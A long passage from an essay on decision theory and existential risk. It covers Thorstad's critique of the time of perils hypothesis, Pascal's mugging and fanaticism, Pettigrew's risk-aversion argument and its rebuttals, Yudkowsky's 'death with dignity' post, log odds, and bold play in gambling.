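The *time of perils* hypothesis is the belief that humanity is passing through a short dangerous period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many worlds discovering science and gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some limit how they use that power and reach safety, while others perish. Anyone who thinks that existential risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable probably needs to accept some version of this hypothesis.

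Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall. People who think it is high mostly blame powerful new technologies, and future technologies will probably be more powerful. The same reasoning suggests that risk will rise unless humanity learns to manage it much better.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord compares it to a young person who still lacks virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad asks how much these virtues could achieve. A government that now protects 5% of the world's population might care up to twenty times as much about extinction if it acted for all of humanity, but the risk would have to fall by a factor of 200 to get from 20% to 0.1%.

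Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument. As people grow richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In his model, existential risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but raises three objections:

- In the model, risk comes from consumption, whereas most people who fear extinction worry about technologies such as engineered diseases and artificial intelligence.
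- Research on safety can create new dangers. A technology that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it.
- The model assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country has an incentive to leave the cost to others.

Settling other planets could also protect humanity by making it unlikely that one disaster would reach everyone. This would work well against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates that they account for very little of the risk. An engineered disease could travel to Mars with its settlers, and a hostile artificial intelligence that controlled Earth could probably reach them too. Settlements around different stars might be far enough apart to offer real protection, but only after thousands of years.

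Thorstad sets aside the argument that artificial intelligence could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks, saying that it raises too many difficult questions for one paper. The omission is important because misaligned artificial intelligence is one of the main reasons people give for high estimates of risk. Someone who thinks that it is the greatest danger, and that aligning artificial intelligence would remove most of the others, has a reason to expect high risk now and low risk later. It is far from clear that alignment would have that effect, since powerful systems could also help people build new weapons.

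Thorstad's objections show that the hypothesis lacks good support, but even a modest chance that it is true matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk will fall to 0.1% after this century, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 99%. Cutting this century's risk by one point is then worth 0.1 × 10*v* + 0.9 × 0.01*v*, or about 1*v*. This is a tenth of its value if the danger is sure to pass, but a hundred times its value if the danger is sure to continue. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the risk will fall would double the value from 0.01*v* to about 0.02*v*.

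This reasoning can go too far. A one-in-a-thousand chance that later risk will be only one in a million per century would add another 10*v*, and people can always imagine an even safer but less likely future. The estimate then depends mostly on scenarios that nobody has much evidence about.

### Several dangers at once

Later dangers reduce the value of surviving the present one because humanity has to survive them all. Other dangers in the same century have the same effect. If two dangers are independent, the chance of surviving both is the product of the chances of surviving each. If one has a 99% chance of causing catastrophe and the other has a 10% chance, the chance of surviving both is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9%.

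| Action | Chance of surviving both dangers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | |
| Remove the 10% danger | 1% | 0.1 points |
| Cut the 99% danger to 98% | 1.8% | 0.9 points |
| Remove the 99% danger | 90% | 89.1 points |
| Remove both | 100% | 99.1 points |

If the 10% danger were the only one, removing it would raise the chance of survival by 10 percentage points. When there is also a 99% danger, removing the 10% danger gains only a hundredth as much, because the people saved would almost certainly die from the other danger. Reducing the larger danger from 99% to 98% does nine times as much good as removing the smaller one completely.

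The *Summary* of Thorstad's paper describes neglecting these other dangers as a further mistake. Its example is a widely cited estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie of the cost of measures to reduce the risk of extinction from disease. The estimate leaves out every other threat to humanity. When Thorstad adds those threats and assumes that the measures work only in this century, the cost per year of life saved rises above the roughly $100 achieved by the best global health programmes.

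One can compare plans to reduce independent dangers by their survival ratios, the factor by which each plan multiplies humanity's chance of survival. Removing a 10% danger multiplies that chance by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, whatever else threatens humanity. Cutting a 99% danger to 98% doubles that chance. If the plans cost the same, the one with the larger ratio is better.

If removing a percentage point of risk takes the same effort for every danger, people should therefore reduce the largest danger first. The same is true if each plan removes the same share of a danger. Cutting each danger by a hundredth of its level would almost double the chance of surviving the 99% danger, but would raise the chance of surviving the 10% danger by only about 0.1%. The exception is a large danger that is very hard to reduce. If the best available plan takes less than about 0.11 percentage points off the 99%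 danger, removing the 10% danger entirely is better, though either plan leaves humanity with about a 1% chance of survival.

Plans against separate dangers also make one another more valuable. Suppose humanity faces ten independent dangers, each with a 37% chance of causing catastrophe. Removing any one of them raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by less than 0.6 percentage points, so the ten gains assessed separately add up to less than 6 points. Removing all ten raises it by 99 points. An agency that judges each project on the assumption that nobody will deal with the other dangers could therefore reject every part of a programme that would be well worth completing.

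These figures change if the dangers are linked. If the 10% danger would strike only in cases where the 99% danger also did, removing it would not change humanity's chance of survival. If it would strike in every case where the 99% danger did not, removing it would raise that chance from zero to 1%.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

The advice to start with the largest danger does not apply to catastrophes that make people poorer without killing everyone. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) study how a society should choose which of several such catastrophes to avert when averting each one takes a substantial share of its income.

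In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to strike at a future date, and each would halve consumption. People value consumption of *C* at −1/*C*, so they mind a loss more when they are already poor. If there were only one catastrophe, they would give up 33% of their consumption, now and at the future date, to avert it. With two, they would give up 40% to avert one of them, because the other will make them poorer and so the consumption they save is worth more to them. Other dangers increase willingness to pay here, whereas they reduce the value of averting extinction.

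But people would pay only 60% to avert both, not 80%, because paying for one project leaves them with less to spend on another. If each project costs 35%, either is worth its price alone, but they should carry out only one:

| Catastrophes averted | Total value |
|---|---|
| Neither | −5 |
| One | −4.62 |
| Both | −4.73 |

Martin and Pindyck summarise their general rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". Measured in utility, let *B* be the proportional benefit of averting a catastrophe and *K* the proportional cost. A society should choose the set of projects with the highest score on

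(1 + the sum of the *B*s) / (the product of the (1 + *K*)s)

Suppose a large catastrophe has a *B* of 1 and a *K* of 0.5, and two smaller ones each have a *B* of 0.6 and a *K* of 0.25. If the society can avert only one, it should choose the large catastrophe, which gives a score of 2/1.5 = 1.33. Averting all three gives 1.37. Averting only the two smaller ones gives the highest score, 2.2/1.5625 = 1.41. A government that averted the worst catastrophe first and then looked for the next would miss this combination.

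The complication arises because people become increasingly reluctant to give up consumption as they grow poorer. If they minded each proportional loss equally, however poor they were, each project could be judged on its own costs and benefits. In a rough application to seven threats, from pandemics to earthquakes, the best set to avert depends on how strong this reluctance is. If it is moderate, society should avert five of them, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. If it is stronger, society should avert the climate catastrophe, an unlikely but severe threat, and not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Averting a major pandemic is worthwhile in both cases. The economists acknowledge that many of the estimates behind these results are guesses.

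Some catastrophes kill many people but leave the survivors about as rich as before. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, model pandemics this way, using the value of a statistical life to convert deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption. They find that society should be willing to give up more than 10% of its consumption to avert future pandemics, and that much of this comes from the separate danger of economic collapse. Each danger still increases the value of averting the other, because most people survive a pandemic and must face whatever comes next.

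Extinction leaves nobody to face later dangers. If a country has a 99% risk of extinction this year and expects a ruinous flood next year, there is only a 1% chance that anyone will be alive to need the flood defences.

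## Very small probabilities of very large gains

If the future holds 10^16 lives, the figure Bostrom uses, then cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. If it is right to act on a probability that small because so much is at stake, the same reasoning seems to support acting on far smaller ones.

### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines an unarmed mugger who tries to talk Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. The money in it is worth one happy day to Pascal, who thinks 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000. The mugger claims magical powers and offers extra days of happy life in exchange. Pascal puts the chance that he will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. At those odds, 10 quadrillion days would be a fair trade, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal can now expect to gain 100 happy days in return for one,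 and he hands over the wallet.

Pascal could have lowered his estimate as the promises grew. He does this early in the conversation, when he gives the mugger a one-in-1,000 chance of repaying ten times the money and a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times the money. If his confidence always fell at least in proportion to the promise, a bigger promise would never improve the deal. His mistake may be to accept one probability for every promise. He might also think that keeping the wallet is just as likely to bring some vast reward, in which case the tiny chances cancel out. But neither reply settles what he should do if he thinks paying gives him a slightly better chance of a vast reward.

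The principle behind his surrender is *fanaticism*. Wilkinson defines it in *In defence of fanaticism* as the view that, for any sure good, however large, any nonzero chance, however tiny, of a large enough finite prize is better. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, also applies the idea to losses, so that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse. Expected utility theory implies fanaticism only if utility has no upper limit.

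### Which small chances are suspect

A person can favour cutting a 99% risk to 98% without being a fanatic. One in a hundred is an ordinary probability, and people who ignore it make obvious mistakes. Wilkinson cites experiments in which many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than a safe one, or would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. The cut also saves 80 million lives in expectation, without counting anyone unborn, so the case for it does not need astronomical stakes.

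If 10,000 people contribute equally to the one-point cut, each lowers the risk by one in a million on average, which is worth 8,000 expected lives. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such work to voting, which people do not usually regard as a mugging. Suppose a vote has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would make each of 50 million citizens $100 better off. The vote is worth an expected $500 to the country, although it will almost certainly change nothing. If everyone ignored one-in-a-million chances, none of the 10,000 would contribute, and they would lose a one-point cut that they all want.

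The comparison with voting is limited because past elections show how often the result is close, whereas the contributor's one-in-a-million chance depends on a judgement that the whole effort will reduce the risk by a full percentage point. Her contribution makes no difference if the effort achieves nothing.

Pascal chooses one in 10 quadrillion because he is unwilling to say zero. The figure is not based on past cases or on a share of a larger effort. He could have defended a figure a thousand times smaller equally well, and the final offer would then have been worth only a tenth of a day. Like the uncertain risk estimates discussed earlier, his figure is too imprecise to support the calculation.

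Some versions of Pascal's mugging are harder to dismiss. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint, citing plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic but minute chances that everyday actions could affect it. A tiny probability can therefore have some basis and still seem a poor reason to act.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this idea, which Monton calls *Nicolausian discounting*.

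Smith argues that people cannot calculate probabilities exactly, so any decision rule must allow for small errors. If people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, they may also ignore outcomes with a probability close enough to zero. Wilkinson replies that a rule for ignoring small probabilities must allow for the same errors. If people may ignore anything below one in a million, they may also ignore anything below two in a million, then three, and eventually everything. Smith prefers a threshold that varies with the choice and can lie below the probability of the least likely outcome, but such a threshold does not rule out fanaticism.

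Monton argues that people live only once and so make too few choices to expect their long shots to succeed. Wilkinson answers that moral choices are different because many people make them, so some of their long shots will succeed. This is a good answer for many separate projects, but it is weaker for a single threat to everyone, where all the contributors succeed or fail together.

Whatever its justification, a threshold leads to strange choices. Suppose people ignore any probability below 10 in a million, and they must choose between two plans:

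- Plan A has an 11-in-a-million chance of saving one person.
- Plan B has a 9-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people.

They have to choose plan A, although plan B saves 72,000 lives in expectation and plan A saves almost none. The same problem arises wherever the threshold is set. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) add, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, that the rule still allows people to sacrifice any sure good for a gamble whose chance of success is just above the threshold, which is hardly less reckless than taking one just below it.

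The rule also depends on how finely people describe the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version, *tail discounting*, which ranks the possible results from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, except to break ties. This version doesn't depend on how finely the outcomes are described, but people would still have to choose plan A.

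### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. In a case he calls Dyson's Wager, a donor has $2,000, which would buy enough bednets to prevent one death from malaria for certain. She could instead fund research on computers made from positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, this research might allow infinitely many blissful lives to exist. Even if the chance were one in 10^100, under expected value theory she should fund the research and let the person die. This seems absurd to Wilkinson too, but he distrusts the feeling because people judge small probabilities badly.

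His main arguments concern consistency. Suppose the donor would give up saving one person for a one-in-a-million chance of saving some vast number, but would not give up saving 1,000 people for a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number at all. If we multiply all the lives in the first choice by 1,000, her preference reverses. That would make sense for money, since a rich person benefits less from each extra dollar, but it is odd if every life counts equally.

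She could avoid the reversal by refusing to give up even a trivial sure good for the one-in-a-million chance. But then she would face the same problem as with plans A and B. Somewhere between one in a million and certainty, there must be two almost identical probabilities where no benefit at the lower one, however large, is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

Setting an upper limit on value has another odd result. How much good the donor can do now would depend on how close the world already is to the limit, and therefore on how many good lives people led in ancient Egypt. She might need to research that history before choosing a charity.

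### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas show that rejecting fanaticism and accepting it both lead to serious problems. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with a probability of 99.9% of 99.9%. Each new ticket multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and she dies that night.

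Every trade looked excellent, but together they were a disaster. There are three ways to respond:

- *Timidity*: she should have refused one of the trades, because at some point no number of extra years can make up for a slight fall in probability.
- *Recklessness*, which is nearly the same as fanaticism: the last ticket really is better than the first.
- *Non-transitivity*: each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

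Timidity can require extreme caution even at ordinary probabilities. Suppose 10^10 happy years are very close to the upper limit on value. A coin toss will give the woman either that many years or an hour of misery. She could switch to a toss that gives her 10^80 happy years if she wins and an hour and one second of misery if she loses. The extra years add almost nothing to the value of winning, so a timid theory can imply that she should refuse because of the extra second.

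A reckless person can also have strange preferences. She would prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good. She would also prefer some gambles with ever larger and less likely prizes to any of the prizes they offer, so whatever she won, she would want to give it back and play again.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), Tarsney argues that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism without giving up other very plausible principles. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should leave unsettled some comparisons between a sure good and a tiny probability of a much greater one, so that they are neither for fanaticism nor against it.

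### When survival is the unlikely outcome

Most of these examples involve a small chance of an extraordinary prize. When catastrophe is nearly certain, however, the unlikely outcome is that people go on living. If they followed a rule for ignoring small probabilities, they might therefore ignore the possibility of their own survival.

The result depends on whether the threshold applies to the probability of an outcome or to the difference an action makes. The table gives the value of a one-percentage-point cut in risk under each rule, with survival worth 100 and catastrophe worth 0. The thresholds are unrealistically high to make the pattern visible.

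| Rule | 99% to 98% | 50% to 49% | 1% to 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignore outcomes less likely than 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignore outcomes less likely than 1.5% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignore differences smaller than 1.5 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 99% to 98% raises the chance of survival from 1% to 2%. If we ignore outcomes with a probability below 3%, the cut is worth nothing, because survival is ignored both before and after it. If we ignore only outcomes below 1.5%, the cut is worth twice its normal value, because survival is ignored at 1% but counts in full at 2%. Ignoring small differences in probability, rather than improbable outcomes, treats every baseline alike, but either threshold would then make all one-point cuts worthless.

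With a more realistic threshold of one in 100,000, the one-point cut in risk keeps its full value under both rules. They still give different values to one person's contribution of one in a million. Her contribution counts if the threshold applies to outcomes, because the chance of survival is already 1%. If the threshold applies to differences, her contribution is worth nothing, and so are those of the other 9,999 people who contribute to the cut.

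The position changes if the chance of survival is only one in a million. People who ignore unlikely outcomes will then ignore the possibility of survival, and will see no value in any plan that leaves the chance of survival below one in 100,000. Tail discounting at least lets them use an improvement in that chance to break a tie between otherwise equal plans, but it doesn't let them give up anything for the improvement.

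A simple rule for ignoring unlikely outcomes can also exclude survival just because people describe it in more detail. If they divide a 1% chance of survival into 2,000 equally likely futures, each has a probability of one in 200,000, and the rule excludes them all. This seems a good reason to reject the rule, since the added detail does not make survival less important.

### Risk aversion and the case for extinction

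Buchak's theory allows a cautious person to give extra weight to bad outcomes instead of ignoring unlikely ones. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that people who are cautious in this way and care about the total happiness of all future people may have reason to prefer extinction.

Pettigrew compares doing nothing with giving money to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount. The other possible futures become more or less likely in proportion. Value is measured in years of extremely happy life. The last column shows the weight Buchak's formula gives each future for a cautious person who raises probabilities to the power of 1.5, which is about the level of caution Pettigrew considers.

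| Future | Value | Probability | Weight for a cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 7 million |

By expected utility, the Happy Future Fund is the best choice and adds about a billion years of extremely happy life. But the cautious person gives the miserable future nearly five times as much weight as the happy one. The fund makes both more likely, so she thinks it does more harm than good and prefers the Quiet End Foundation. Her caution is not extreme, since she would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species of bird about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

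A high baseline risk strengthens the argument. If the risk of extinction is 99% and the other futures keep their relative probabilities, she gives the miserable future about 47 times as much weight as the happy one. This is because the less likely a good outcome is, the more sharply her caution reduces its weight.

Pettigrew thinks the argument may apply even to people who are not cautious themselves. He imagines eight roped climbers who agree about how good reaching the summit would be and how bad an injury would be. Five would risk going on, three would not, and the leader has no time to consult them. He thinks she should turn back, which suggests that people who impose risks on others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long run future*, Buchak similarly holds that decisions affecting future people call for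 a high degree of risk avoidance by default. Pettigrew does not say whether we should accept the conclusion about extinction or reject the moral assumptions that lead to it.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, offer a simpler explanation of the climbing case: the leader should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. They also point out that our choices affect which people will exist and how cautious they will be. Suppose a woman can have a child now, who will have an equal chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and will grow up cautious. Or she can wait and have a different child, who will certainly have a fairly good life but will grow up to love risk. If she has the cautious child, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have waited, and if she waits, the other child's attitude implies that she should have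 taken the gamble.

Their most practical reply is that extinction is a poor way to prevent a miserable future. However cautious people are, a happy or middling future is a better alternative to a miserable one than extinction is, so they could work directly against dangers such as permanent totalitarianism. Realistic ways of hastening extinction, such as war or catastrophic climate change, could also leave survivors in a much worse world.

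This is a strong reply to the Quiet End Foundation, but it does not fully defend the Happy Future Fund. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh allow that early extinction might be better than late extinction if those were the only options. With Pettigrew's numbers, a cautious person would still oppose a plan that made survival more likely unless it also made the future less likely to be miserable.

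## Choosing plans when success is unlikely

Someone who wants humanity to survive, but thinks it probably won't, still has to decide what to work on. Under expected utility theory, she should choose the plan that adds the most percentage points to the chance of survival for the resources it uses. That advice is hard to follow for long, because a gain of a tenth of a point is weak motivation for years of work, and disappointment can lead people to adopt wishful or desperate plans.

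### Death with Dignity

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a blog post about this predicament. He had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied how to make advanced AI behave as its makers intend. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

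Yudkowsky thought humanity would almost certainly fail at *alignment*, the task of getting AI systems that are smarter than people to pursue the goals people give them. He expected no existing line of research to be ready in time. He also thought a company that learned its system was dangerous would carry on because its rivals were close behind. He rounded the chance of survival to 0%. People no longer had the usual motive for trying, because even doubling that chance would leave it at about 0%.

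He therefore proposed that people instead aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity in log odds of survival, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of survival to the chance of catastrophe. A project that doubles the odds of survival adds one bit of dignity, whether the odds start at one to a million or one to two.

The idea comes from the *logistic curve*. If *x* is the log odds in bits, the chance of survival is 1/(1 + 2^(−*x*)). That is about 0.1% when *x* is −10, 50% when *x* is 0 and 99.9% when *x* is 10. Plotted against *x*, the chance of survival forms an S, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. Yudkowsky thought humanity was far down the flat part at the bottom, where even a large improvement in the odds barely changes the chance of survival. If the graph shows log odds instead, the S becomes a straight line and every doubling of the odds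 looks equally big.

Despite the name, he told readers to keep working, since giving up would not raise the log odds. He also told them to believe what the evidence supported and to say so openly. He saw a slim hope that he had misunderstood the problem and it was easier than he thought, and he wanted people to be ready to take advantage if so.

Yudkowsky later endorsed a clarification that the jokes were the title and the last answer, in which he pretends to reassure a reader that the whole post is a joke. MIRI had not adopted dying as a strategy, and 0% was a loose way of speaking. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish also took most of the post seriously, because he had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other days.

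Yudkowsky's estimates have stayed grim. *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a 2025 New York Times profile, opens with him telling the reporter that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. That year he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his September 2026 essay *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares repeats that everyone on Earth will most likely die if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques.

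But Yudkowsky and Soares now put much of their effort into preventing anyone from building superhuman AI. MIRI (2025) describes moving from technical research, its main focus until about 2022, to raising the alarm. Soares wrote in 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, celebrate "still being alive and fighting" and ask for everyone's help. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares puts the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at over 50%. Soares does not consider this inevitable and says he does everything he can to prevent it. He has also stopped saving for retirement, an example of the dead-anyway effect.

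A rough calculation shows why the change of focus could make sense. Suppose there is a 70% chance that someone builds the dangerous system and a 99% chance that it then kills everyone. Doubling the odds that nobody builds it raises the chance of that outcome from 30% to 46% and the chance of survival by about 16 points. Doubling the odds of surviving the finished system raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 points. Each doubling, considered on its own, looks like one bit of dignity as Yudkowsky defined it.

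### Log odds as a goal

If we know the chance of survival under each of two plans, log odds and probability always rank the plans the same way, because one rises whenever the other does. But they differ on how much better one plan is than the other, which matters when the chances themselves are uncertain.

Suppose one plan gives a known 2% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give 0.1% or 10%, depending on facts nobody knows yet. The first has log odds of −5.61 bits. The second has either −9.96 or −3.17, an average of −6.57, so the first plan has higher expected log odds. But the second plan's overall chance of survival is 5.05%, about two and a half times as high as the first's. Its average of −6.57 bits equals the log odds of a plan with a known chance of only 1.04%.

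Someone who maximised expected log odds would also pay not to learn which of the second plan's two possible chances is the real one. Before she learns this, her overall chance under that plan is 5.05%, or −4.23 bits. A free test that told her would lower her average log odds to −6.57 bits without making anyone less likely to survive.

Above 50%, the bias reverses. She would turn down a guaranteed 98% chance of survival for a gamble equally likely to give her a 90% or a 99.9% chance, although her overall chance with the gamble is only 94.95%.

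She can avoid all this by combining the possibilities into one probability before converting it to log odds. She will then make the same choices as if she had not used log odds. She can measure probability in log odds without treating equal gains in log odds as equally valuable, just as people can count wealth in dollars without thinking that every dollar does them equal good.

In percentage points, a doubling of the odds is worth very different amounts depending on where it starts.

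| Chance of survival | After doubling the odds | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 points |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 points |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 points |

This gives people a reason to favour work that would help if things are more hopeful than they seem. Suppose a researcher is 90% confident that the problem is hard and the chance of survival is 0.1%, but allows a 10% chance that it is easier and the chance of survival is 50%. One project would double the odds only if the problem is hard, and another only if it is easy. Measured by expected log odds, the first project is nine times as good, because it has a 90% chance of doubling the odds and the second has a 10% chance. But the first adds only 0.09 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, while the second adds 1.67, nearly nineteen times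 as much.

Yudkowsky seems to have adjusted his own effort according to how much it could raise the probability of survival. He wrote that he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when the chance of survival looked roughly even, because the same effort raises the probability more at those odds. By 2022 he was taking more time off.

Log odds are more defensible as a guide when other people will continue the work. Doubling the odds of survival ten times raises a 0.1% chance to about 51%. The first doubling adds only 0.1 percentage points and the last adds nearly 17, but the last would add far less without the other nine. Someone who judges the first doubling by its immediate effect will undervalue it, much like the agency that assesses ten dangers one at a time. A gambler who expects many more good bets has a similar reason to think in proportions of her money.

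This defence depends on the later steps being likely. If she is confident that nine more doublings will follow, humanity's chance of survival is already about a third, and 0.1% is only what the chance would be if everyone stopped now. If she doubts that they will follow, her step is worth little more than the tenth of a percentage point it adds. Either way, she has to estimate what other people will do, and she can't get that estimate by counting bits.

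### Playing to your outs

Ladish accepted the aim of raising humanity's log odds but found "dying with dignity" a depressing way to describe it. He preferred "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A good player who is far behind works out which cards could still win her the game, her "outs", and plays so that she will win if she draws one. She may be tempted to limit her losses instead, but that usually means losing more slowly.

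If a card player has one draw left and only two of the 40 cards in her deck can save her, she has a 5% chance of drawing one of them. In the other 95% of cases, she loses whatever she does. The sure-thing principle therefore lets her ignore those cases and prepare for the card she needs, without believing that she will draw it.

Yudkowsky warns in his post against a careless version of this reasoning. Someone may admit that her clever scheme rests on an unlikely assumption, but argue that she should act as if it were true because otherwise everyone is dead. But the cases where the assumption is false are seldom as hopeless as the 38 useless cards. Suppose the chance of survival is 2% without her scheme, and her assumption has a 5% chance of being true. If it is true, the scheme raises the chance of survival to 40%. If it is false, the scheme wastes people and money that other efforts needed,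 and the chance falls to zero. The scheme looks like a twentyfold improvement if she considers only the case where her assumption is true, but the overall chance of survival is 5% of 40%, or 2%, the same as without the scheme.

Each added convenient assumption also makes a plan less likely to apply. A person who makes four, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, is planning for about one possible future in 600. Yudkowsky thought this kind of argument could justify betting everything on an improbable assumption only once, if ever, and that people who reason this way do not keep count. He also expected any scheme in an untested field to do much worse in practice than on paper.

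The researcher can still prefer the project that helps if the problem is easy, because she gave the easy case a 10% chance and kept it at 10% throughout. It would be a mistake to raise that chance to 100% because the alternative is unbearable.

Ladish agrees with the warning but distinguishes comfortable assumptions from things that have to go right in any successful plan. If survival needs three independent achievements, each with a 20% chance, the chance of all three is 0.8%. Someone who raises one of those chances to 40% doubles the total to 1.6%, even if she expects the other two to fail.

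Some readers who replied to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* thought the card game was a misleading model, because a player can often list her outs but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive. People who play to the outs they can think of may destroy others they never noticed. One reader added that an out may be that the next few turns go better than expected, in which case sensible ordinary play is better than almost any special plan. This seems right to me for most real dangers, where the pessimist's forecast is among the things most likely to be wrong.

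Ladish answered that he knew of no outs and was working on things that an out might require. By that point his advice is nearly the same as Yudkowsky's, and he says the two differ in mindset, not strategy. There is little evidence on which mindset works better. Ladish mentions a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing that every plan would fail. He is very confident that Yudkowsky's phrase does him more harm than good, but only somewhat confident that his own phrase helps him and people like him.

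### Bold play

In a casino, it can be correct to take bigger risks when a plan will probably fail anyway. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage explained why in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*.

A gambler has 1 unit of money and needs 10 by morning, and any smaller sum is useless to her. The casino offers even-money bets that she wins 45% of the time. If she bets one unit at a time until she reaches 10 or has nothing left, she succeeds about 3.5% of the time. *Bold play* means staking everything on each bet, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. If she wins her first three bets, she has 8 and stakes 2. If she then loses, she has 6 left and stakes 4. Bold play gives her a 6.8% chance of reaching 10, almost twice as high, and Dubins and Savage proved that no other strategy does better in a game of this kind.

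Bold play works because it exposes less money to the casino's advantage. On average, she loses a tenth of what she stakes. She stakes about 6.5 units in total before the game ends if she makes small bets, but only about 3.2 with bold play.

The advantage disappears if the bets are fair, and reverses if they favour her.

| Chance of winning each bet | Success with one-unit bets | Success with bold play |
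|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 55% | 21% | 14% |

So a low chance of success does not by itself justify boldness. In the last row she will probably fail whatever she does, and she should still bet small. This holds even when failure is almost certain. If she has to turn 1 unit into 1,000 with bets that she wins 51% of the time, one-unit bets succeed in about 3.9% of cases and bold play in about 0.1%.

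For a threat to everyone, the best plan therefore depends on whether ordinary efforts help or hurt on average. If each year of patient work makes survival slightly more likely, people should keep at it, even if the chance of survival is only 1%. If each year makes things worse and only a large gamble could reverse this, the casino is a better model. The gambler also knows her odds exactly, gets nothing if she falls short and risks only her own money, conditions that seldom hold for people facing a real catastrophe.

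### Gambling when a loss is likely

People facing a loss may gamble even when the odds don't justify it. In a study by Kahneman and Tversky, 92% of people preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. The gamble loses 3,200 on average, so they accepted a larger average loss for a chance of losing nothing.

This is part of what psychologists call the *fourfold pattern*. People seek risk when a gain is unlikely, as when they buy lottery tickets, and avoid it when a gain is likely. With losses, they avoid risk when the loss is unlikely, as when they buy insurance, and seek it when the loss is likely. Kahneman and Tversky attributed the pattern partly to people overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones, which also helps produce the certainty effect.

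Much of the evidence came from gambles with imaginary money, but Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund, in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, gave students $22 each and offered them real gambles. One group of 32 named the most they would pay to play a gamble, or to avoid it if it could only lose them money. Another group of 64 chose between each gamble and its average value in cash.

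| Gamble | Average value | Mean price named | Share who chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $20 | $2 | $4.90 to play | 50% |
| 80% chance of winning $20 | $16 | $12.20 to play | 56% |
| 10% chance of losing $20 | −$2 | $5.70 to avoid | 69% |
| 80% chance of losing $20 | −$16 | $12.60 to avoid | 41% |

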